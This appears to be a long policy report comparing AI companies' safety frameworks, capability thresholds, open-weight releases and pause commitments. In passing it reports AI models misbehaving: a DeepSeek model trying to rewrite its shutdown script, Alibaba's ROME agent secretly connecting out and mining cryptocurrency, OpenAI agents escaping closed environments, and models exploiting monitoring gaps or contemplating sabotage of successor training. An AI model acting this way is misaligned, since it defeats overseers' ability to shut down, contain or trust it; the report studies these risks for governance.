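All three leaders want to build superintelligence, and all object to a developer deciding what an AI should value and then trusting it to act on those values. Zuckerberg thinks this gives the developer too much power, Musk doubts that anyone can choose the right morality, and Suleyman does not want AI to have a will of its own.

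Suleyman, Zuckerberg and Musk disagree most about autonomy. Suleyman would restrict it from the start. Zuckerberg would have people direct most AI, but would let some systems improve themselves and pursue their own goals. Musk's argument matters most if an AI becomes fully autonomous, because an AI that people could still switch off would not need a reason to spare them.

Meta and Microsoft in particular differ on openness. Zuckerberg thinks publishing model weights helps keep power distributed. Suleyman's plan depends on keeping systems within limits, which no company can enforce on a model that other people have downloaded and changed.

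Each plan also depends on what other companies do. A medical system from Microsoft would not protect anyone from a general superintelligence built by a rival, and Suleyman admits that developers of less safe systems may move faster. He concludes that companies and governments must coordinate. Zuckerberg has rejected a coordinated slowdown, as Forlini reported in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (2026), and argues that delaying American models by even a month could help foreign competitors.

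## DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral: what they say and do about extreme risk

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral rarely discuss human extinction, but they have published the weights of many capable models. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that none of the four had published a safety framework. DeepSeek released one on 3 December. The June finding is the latest available for the other three.

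### What the Chinese companies want to build

All three Chinese companies are aiming for AGI. DeepSeek calls itself a research team "dedicated to exploring AGI" through open source. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI might be two, five or ten years away, but would arrive within our lifetimes. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, told a conference in Wuzhen that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, especially on jobs.

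Alibaba has the most ambitious stated goal. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was now certain and that the ultimate aim was superintelligence. He expects AI to learn first from human writing, then to act in the world with tools, and finally to improve itself. Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI treat that last step, recursive self-improvement, as a reason to slow down.

Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July 2026 that the company would start a "Touch High" plan for AGI research, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). Nine months earlier, Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. The two positions are compatible if Z.ai stops at AGI, but the company has not explained how it would recognise that it had reached AGI or what it would do then.

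### What they disclose about their models

DeepSeek used to publish little about severe dangers. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, it rated the safety of its R1 model as moderate, and as better with its online service's filters added. That month DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology outlet, relayed a newspaper report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The company did not disclose what it had tested or when.

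Experts told the outlet that Chinese companies keep such results private because Beijing is wary of AI's dangers and bad news could damage confidence in the market. Sarah Sun, who runs an AI governance non-profit in Singapore, said American companies publish risk reports partly to help raise money.

DeepSeek became more open in late 2026. It commissioned Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, to test its V4-Pro model, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. In one test the model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. It did so in 40% of runs without DeepSeek's filters and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported that the company's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, but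 could still exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper on an agent called ROME by researchers connected with the company, reports that during training the agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to do either. The researchers found out because a firewall flagged the traffic.

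Z.ai was the only one of the four to answer the institute's survey, and the reviewers credited it with some protections against the dangers of using models internally. In August 2026 it postponed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, a model it said rivalled Anthropic's Mythos 5 at cyber defence. A Concordia researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly give safety as a reason for such a delay.

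### DeepSeek's new policy

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng, 2026), the company will evaluate what a model can do in each area, whether it tends to do it, and whether safeguards reduce the risk enough. A model that could deceive people but does not tend to would therefore count as less dangerous than one that deceives them readily.

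DeepSeek will approve online access and the publication of weights separately. For weights, it will compare each model with others already on the market and place it in one of three tiers for each danger:

| Tier | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
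| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented margin of safety, and the committee's approval |

DeepSeek uses a red-line analysis to estimate how close a model comes to an intolerable level of danger. It will also test every model without its online filters before publishing the weights.

The weakness of the tiers is that they depend on what other developers have released. Suppose a rival published a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. A slightly weaker DeepSeek model would then be L1 for biological danger and would not need a red-line analysis. DeepSeek could reasonably answer that its model would add little danger, because a terrorist would choose the stronger one. But if every developer reasoned this way, there would soon be many such models, and more people would find and use them. To partly address this, DeepSeek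 will estimate each release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as the amount it adds, and it promises not to release a model whose remaining risk it considers unacceptable.

Much depends on who makes that judgement, because the policy relies on experts instead of numerical limits and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full safety analysis of L3 models. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the company's safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, notes that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep promises they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

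### Leaving extreme risk to the state

Chinese developers also work under rules that their American competitors do not face. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. By April 2025 the register listed 3,739 tools from about 2,353 firms, according to an article republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Most of the required tests check a model's output, such as whether it undermines the state or discriminates against a group.

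Official guidance now covers more extreme dangers. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, includes preventing loss of control among its five principles. The committee warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that humans might become unable to predict or control how fast and in what direction it develops. Companies helped write the framework, which also has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. The framework is not law, and its first priority is promoting AI innovation.

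In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (then Zhipu), signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body with close government ties. They agreed to set up safety teams, try to break their own models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and support research on frontier safety. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these do not include setting a threshold for intolerable risk or stopping if a company cannot stay below it.

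There is a good case for letting the government take the lead. A state can bind every developer in its territory and punish those who disobey, so a careful company need not lose business to a careless one. It also has more authority than a company's managers to balance safety against other public interests. Amodei has called legislation the only solution to the commercial pressure on AI companies. A Chinese developer that follows the rules and leaves the rest to regulators could say it already accepts the arrangement he wants.

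The Future of Life Institute's reviewers rejected this defence, writing that for highly advanced AI, deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity". They attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to the regulations those companies operate under. Yi Zeng, who heads a Beijing institute on AI safety, was one of the seven reviewers, but individual grades are confidential.

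The reviewers' criticism is strongest for dangers that arise before a model reaches the public. The 2023 rules do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public, so they would not have covered ROME's cryptocurrency mining. Regulators would also struggle to write rules against such behaviour unless companies investigated and reported it. Some people in the companies seem to agree. According to the article on MEXC, a paper from DeepSeek and Alibaba recommends independent verification of leading AI firms and warns that exemptions for open-source AI could create risks. DeepSeek's new policy also shows that a Chinese company can publish its own plan for extreme risks without waiting for the state to require one.

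### Mistral's objection

Mistral's leaders doubt that AI poses an extreme risk. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that talk of AGI was "about creating God" and that, as an atheist, he did not believe in it. A year later he said he worried more about people losing skills because they let AI do their thinking. On this view, focusing on extinction takes time away from addressing harms that are already happening.

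He and his colleagues also argue that such fears help the companies already in the lead. A start-up may not be able to pay for the lawyers and hundreds of safety tests that Google can easily afford. While the European Union was negotiating its AI Act in 2023, Mistral wanted lawmakers to regulate uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and to leave the underlying models largely alone. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company, warned that the law could kill Mistral.

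The final Act does regulate the models. If a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its developer must test it, reduce severe dangers, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Publishing the weights does not remove these duties. The law presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Outsiders can estimate a model's total as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (fragments of text) in training. Mistral Large 2, from 2024, has 123 billion parameters, so training it on more than about 13.6 trillion tokens would have exceeded the threshold. Mistral has not published how many tokens it used.

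Mistral has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. The European Commission (2025) lets developers use the code's safety and security chapter to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. That chapter requires a safety framework, but developers may send it to regulators without publishing it in full. Mistral may therefore have a framework that the public has not seen, although it promised in Seoul to publish one.

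Critics reply that present and extreme dangers do not compete as directly as Mistral's leaders suggest. A team that tests whether a model helps criminals break into hospital computers is working on both. A warning can also be true even if it helps Google, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have given similar warnings without a frontier company to protect. Mistral has a commercial interest too, because lighter rules would save it money. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently downplayed the risk. Their main objection was that the leaders had not set out any strategy for controlling or aligning advanced AI.

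If Pachocki is right that AI can become dangerous without matching people at everything, Mistral's models may need safeguards against severe harm even if Mensch is right that AGI is a poor way to think about the technology.

### What releasing the weights changes

Z.ai protects GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's computers, so people who download the weights get only the training, and they can undo much of it. In Concordia's shutdown test, for example, the DeepSeek model resisted shutdown more than three times as often without filters as with them, and people who download it get the unfiltered version unless they add filters themselves.

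As with Meta's open models, the developer also cannot recall the weights if a danger is discovered later. Tests before release may miss such dangers, since better tools or instructions often make an old model more capable. And if a model began to copy itself and pursue its own aims, nobody could turn off every copy at once.

Open developers reply that secrecy is dangerous too. Popa (2026) reports in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* that Tang has argued that security comes from openness instead of barriers. Researchers outside a company can study published weights without its permission, and much safety research depends on this, including Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, which trained small open models. But nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code, so outside scrutiny makes it more likely that someone will find a dangerous fault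 but does not guarantee it.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese developers also say cybersecurity teams can inspect open models, adapt them and use them for defence. A hospital could run one on its own computers without sending patient data abroad. The argument about defence, like OpenAI's case for giving defenders good models, is stronger for software than for pathogens. Delaying the release of weights, as Z.ai did, can give defenders time to fix software flaws, but a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute.

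The last argument is about power, as it is for Zuckerberg. DeepSeek argues that open weights reduce society's dependence on any single point of failure. But open weights spread power unevenly, because large models need expensive machines. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of thirty 80-gigabyte chips. A university or a government could run such a model, but few households could.

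Alibaba has not published the weights of Qwen4-Max, though it did publish those of earlier Qwen flagships, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). A company can charge more easily for a model that nobody else can run, so the decision is weak evidence of Alibaba's view of the dangers. Openness may also depend on the Chinese government, which was considering limits on foreign access to the country's best open models when Tang made his case. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts expected rules to change as Chinese models caught up with the frontier. If new rules blocked foreign access to the weights, foreign users would have to rely on a Chinese company's servers for its best models, and the company or the state could cut them off.

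## Which dangers the published safety frameworks count, and where they draw the line

DeepSeek assigns a model to a tier by comparing it with what rivals have already released. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI mostly start from particular dangers, but they count different ones and decide differently when a model has become too dangerous. One company could therefore have to tighten its security for a model that would require no action at another.

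### The common procedure

Most safety frameworks follow roughly the same steps. The company names a danger, such as a novice making a biological weapon. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its ordinary safeguards would no longer be enough. It tests its models, and if one reaches the threshold, it applies stronger safeguards. Its leaders then decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue. Companies set thresholds in advance because once they have a finished model and waiting customers, they have a strong incentive to judge the danger acceptable.

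*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version of this procedure, based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then ties a measure of how dangerous the model is to a measure of how well its safeguards work. For example, if a model solved 60% of a set of virology problems, the company might have to show that its filters blocked 99% of attempts to misuse it. A company that doesn't state its risk tolerance still accepts some risk, but outsiders can't tell how much.

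AI companies' thresholds are rarely that exact, partly because testing is difficult. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because they could miss new dangers or raise false alarms. In the same review, Anthropic (2026) found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try a problem several times, and omitting them can make a dangerous model look safe.

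### Which dangers count

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 dates from September 2025, and xAI's Risk Management Framework from August 2025. Meta published a Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 and its broader Advanced AI Scaling Framework in 2026.

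| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | One threshold | Covered | Covered |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Two thresholds | One threshold | Covered | Covered |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | No separate category | No separate category |
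| Misalignment or loss of control | One threshold | Risk tiers in a separate legal framework | Exploratory thresholds | Covered | Covered |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Risk tiers in a separate legal framework | One threshold | No separate category | No separate category |
| Internal deployment | Risk reports cover some unreleased models | Some safeguards | Review at the AI research thresholds | No separate category | No separate category |

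Anthropic's lack of a cyberattack threshold is surprising, given Mythos's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but said the right threshold was not yet clear. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category without settling what the threshold should be. Anthropic still tests for these abilities and says it delayed Mythos because of them. But its policy has no cyber threshold that outsiders could have used to predict that delay, or could use to predict future ones.

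OpenAI has two levels for cyberattack capability, High and Critical. A model is High if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. The 2025 framework had not specified the safeguards for that level, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, so OpenAI had to work them out as the model approached it. OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework when it first thought Astra might be Critical. Most of the framework then in place dated from 2023, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted.

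The companies agree most about biological and chemical weapons, which all five cover. Anthropic separates known weapons from new ones. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the threshold for new weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to design them. Anthropic has in mind weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The distinction affects the safeguards, because a filter that stops a lone novice may not stop a team with millions of dollars and months to look for a way round it.

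For misalignment, Anthropic considers how people use a model as well as what it can do. A model crosses the threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive systems, and it can act covertly well enough that it could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences later. Anthropic thinks this is most likely inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with its successor's training or with the evidence that the successor is safe. The same model might be below the threshold if it only answered customers' questions.

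Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not cover this danger. OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how OpenAI responded, with tighter security in its research environments and more monitoring of models' written reasoning. If a model has reached one of Google DeepMind's AI research thresholds, the company requires a safety review before using it widely in-house.

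### Four ways to draw a line

OpenAI bases its thresholds mainly on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much extra harm the model would cause. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could therefore be High at OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. For example, a model that could break into a typical company's computers would have the ability OpenAI worries about, but it might cause little extra harm if criminals already had cheap tools that worked as well. Google DeepMind's approach is closer to what people care about but harder to test, because it requires a forecast of what attackers would do with and without the model.

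Meta's 2025 framework took the idea of additional harm further. Meta described threat scenarios that could end in catastrophe, then asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of them. Meta would rate a model Critical if it did so and Meta could not reduce the danger, but only High if it gave significant help without making the whole scenario possible.

This test keeps a company from restricting information that anyone can find in a library. But the word "uniquely" makes it very demanding. If two companies each had a model that could guide an attacker through every step, neither model would be unique. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risk against competitors' could weaken their standards together. A model that helped with the hardest four of five steps could also make catastrophe far more likely without making the scenario possible by itself.

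xAI uses benchmark scores. Its 2025 framework requires that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. For loss of control, it requires that the model lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they believe when someone puts pressure on them. Both limits are exact, and anyone with the test could check them. But a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass, and honesty on a test is weak evidence that people could shut the model down. xAI calls these limits conditions for releasing a model, despite the missing release procedure that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised.

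For each threshold, Anthropic now describes the argument a developer should be able to make, for example that thieves who stole the model would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It stopped setting fixed lists of safeguards for future models because it found them too rigid. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. This approach lets a developer consider unexpected evidence that a fixed test would miss, but a company that assesses its own argument may be too easily persuaded.

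### A model that can do most of an AI researcher's job

Suppose a company has a model that can turn a research idea into code, run the experiment and write up the result as well as most of its staff. People still choose which ideas to pursue and deal with the hardest problems. This model could help start recursive self-improvement even if the company never sold it.

A model would cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it replaced all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if it saw or expected AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seemed likely to accelerate progress further.

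Doubling the rate of progress takes more than doubling a year's improvement, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient, a 9-fold improvement. Two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). A model that doubled every researcher's output might fall well short of that, because the supply of chips would still limit experiments.

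Anthropic's 2025 policy had a lower threshold, the full automation of entry-level research work, and the model in this example would probably have crossed it. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy, and it revised the new threshold's wording in April and July. The July revision made clear that a constant or slowing pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if AI tools were making that pace much faster than it would otherwise have been.

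A critic could say that Anthropic moved the line as its models approached it. Anthropic says the onset of self-improvement has proved hard to define, and it publishes each change with a reason. In a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026, it said it had met the new threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that one day earlier the company said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of Anthropic's research.

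Once it has met the threshold, Anthropic plans to do the following:

- pursue ambitious projects to protect its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats or suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- test Claude's behaviour systematically, including by examining its internal workings
- become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them
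- publish its progress, subject to outside review.

Anthropic had already completed the fourth of these for its biological weapons filters on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Its policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, such as preventing even a company's chief executive from misusing its models, but Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other companies don't. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

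The model in this example would almost certainly count as High for self-improvement under OpenAI's framework. A model reaches that level if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI would then have to protect the model more strongly against theft. AI Lab Watch lists only security controls for this level, whereas a High rating for biology or cyberattack also requires safeguards against misuse before release.

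The model would be Critical only if it were a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time that a comparable advance took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. The fivefold speed-up is much more demanding than Anthropic's doubling. If AI tripled a company's rate of progress, the company could have crossed Anthropic's threshold but be well below OpenAI's highest one. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI said in September its agents did three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. That figure measures the amount of work, which could grow much faster than the progress it produces.

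Google DeepMind has one threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and a higher one for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a similar cost. The example falls short of full automation, so it would meet only the lower threshold, and only if AI progress had already sped up substantially. The company would then need tighter security and a safety review before using the model widely.

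Meta and xAI have no separate category for automated AI research. Meta would have to assess a model capable of it under loss of control, cyberattack or weapons. xAI could apply its honesty test, but the model might pass while doing most of the work on its successor.

### Risk reports and outside review

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must explain how dangerous the company's models are, what safeguards it has, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, including any that do large-scale research fully autonomously. The reports are meant to let outsiders follow the reasoning behind a decision as well as learn the result.

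In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would probably do little harm, and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. It adds that its safeguards would probably catch much of the harm if one of these claims were wrong. It also lists ways this argument could fail, for instance if models recognise tests more often than it thinks.

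The 186-page report covered two unreleased models more capable than Mythos 5, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic raised its risk rating for AI tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". It cited recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models carried out during internal tests.

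METR, which had access to a private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought Anthropic might have crossed its automated-research threshold by then. Anthropic had reported that AI progress was less than twice as fast as normal. METR calculated from the private figures that it was 1.97 times as fast. If a normal year brings a 9-fold improvement, a year at that pace would bring about a 76-fold improvement, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it.

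A result that close depends on judgements about the baseline and about how much of the speed-up came from AI instead of extra staff or chips, and the public can't check those judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. That worry is reasonable in a race, but the removal means readers have to trust METR. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, a research centre that studies AI policy, welcomed the risk reports for making the company more transparent but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

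### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, most adapted from other high-risk industries. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

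They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve on every criterion:

| Part of risk management | Median company | Best practice from all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could therefore score three times the median by making only promises that competitors have already made. Governance has the most room for improvement, perhaps because companies can copy governance practices from other industries. Analysing the risk of a new kind of AI, by contrast, requires methods that researchers are still developing.

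No company scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how they would measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet listed. For loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

These scores rate documents and don't measure how safe a company is. A company could be more careful than its vague framework suggests, or it could copy an excellent framework and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not how well it would work, and the scoring involved some subjective judgement. The study also came out in 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite and Meta's new framework. Its main conclusion was that outsiders would struggle to use the frameworks to predict a company's decisions or tell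 whether it had kept its commitments. That conclusion still applies to a policy based on arguments that the company assesses itself.

### The case for common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues think companies should share a common way of measuring each danger and a minimum threshold for it, though any company could set a stricter one. At present, a company can choose a weaker threshold, claim to be as safe as its competitors and pressure them to follow. They cite an earlier review by METR, in which three of the twelve published policies had no capability thresholds.

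For misuse, they would measure expected harm. For each kind of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The harm due to AI is the expected harm from attacks with AI minus the expected harm without it, added up over every kind of attack. An attack usually has several stages, and all of them must succeed. If the stages have a 50%, 40% and 10% chance of success, the whole attack works 2% of the time. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is then $100 million a year. If a model raised the chance of completing the last stage from 10% to 15%, and cheaper attacks led to 1,500 attempts, the expected harm would be $225 million, of which $125 million would be due to the model.

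They then multiply the added harm by a factor for how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary online access, less than 1 for access limited to approved users, and can be more than 1 for published weights. If the factor for published weights were 2, the model in this example would add $250 million of harm. Publishing a model's weights could therefore put it over a limit that it stays under when customers use it online.

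The formula's weakness is its inputs. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth as much. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other values as illustrations. They found too little evidence to propose a threshold for biological weapons, so the formula mainly shows which evidence is missing. Companies and regulators would still learn more from disagreeing about a particular number than about the word "severe".

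For automated research, they propose a threshold based on how fast AI is improving. A reviewer would measure the normal trend in progress and check whether a new model had broken it. They think this would fit the existing thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so agreement should be easiest here. But a trend is visible only after a company has built the models that produced it. Anthropic also counts acceleration it expects, which gives earlier warning but depends on forecasts that outsiders can't easily audit. A common rule could, at minimum, count observed progress, and also require companies to show an auditor their forecasts well before they reach the threshold.

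### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the risks of using models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is small for a company such as OpenAI, though a public finding that it had violated its framework could do it more harm.

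SB 53 lets companies choose most of their own thresholds, so it is much harder to enforce against a company that promised only to "consider" acting than against one that broke an exact promise. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

The European Union's rules are more specific about which dangers a company must assess. Its code of practice, which requires signatories to have a safety framework, names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. When the code appeared in July 2025, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses is still bound by the AI Act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

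These laws have led companies to write second frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for the same four dangers as the European code, including the two that its Preparedness Framework does not track, manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law required. Anthropic also addresses its legal duties in separate documents, and its own policy does not use California's definition of catastrophic risk.

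Separate documents let a company promise more than the law requires without a lawyer checking every sentence. But they may also leave its most ambitious promises outside the framework that regulators can enforce. For example, if Anthropic failed to carry out its plans for automated research, California might have to show that those plans were part of the framework Anthropic adopted under SB 53 before it could fine the company.

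## Whether a company would stop on its own

Anthropic used to promise that it would stop training more powerful models if its safeguards didn't keep pace with them. It dropped that promise in February 2026, then chose to delay its next model that November. OpenAI halted some of its most advanced training twice in 2026, both times after its agents broke out of closed environments. Published commitments have therefore been only a rough guide to when a company stops.

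### How Anthropic's duty to pause became an option

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models advance faster than its safeguards. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its restrictions.

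*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), explains that version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy widened the exception in October 2024. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. This is a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards, or not pause, because of what rivals do. Anthropic had promised to pause only if it couldn't meet its required safeguards, so lowering them could also remove the need to pause.

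Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the promise and turned some of the strongest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, which quotes those words, reports that a narrower pause replaced the old one and depends on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders. In April, Anthropic added that "we remain free to take measures such as pausing" even when the policy doesn't require it.

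Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. One was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but they couldn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The company could not use such unclear evidence to make a strong case for other developers to act.

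Its other reasons were that governments had moved slowly on safety and become more interested in competitiveness, and that no single company could put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone. The research institute RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. But the promise mattered most in the situation Anthropic described, where a model needs protection that nobody can provide. The 2023 policy would have required the company to stop in that situation, whereas it may now continue but must publish the gap between its safeguards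 and those it recommends.

An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its word, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, but rivals and regulators can't rely much on a promise that a company withdraws before it becomes hard to keep.

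### The clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

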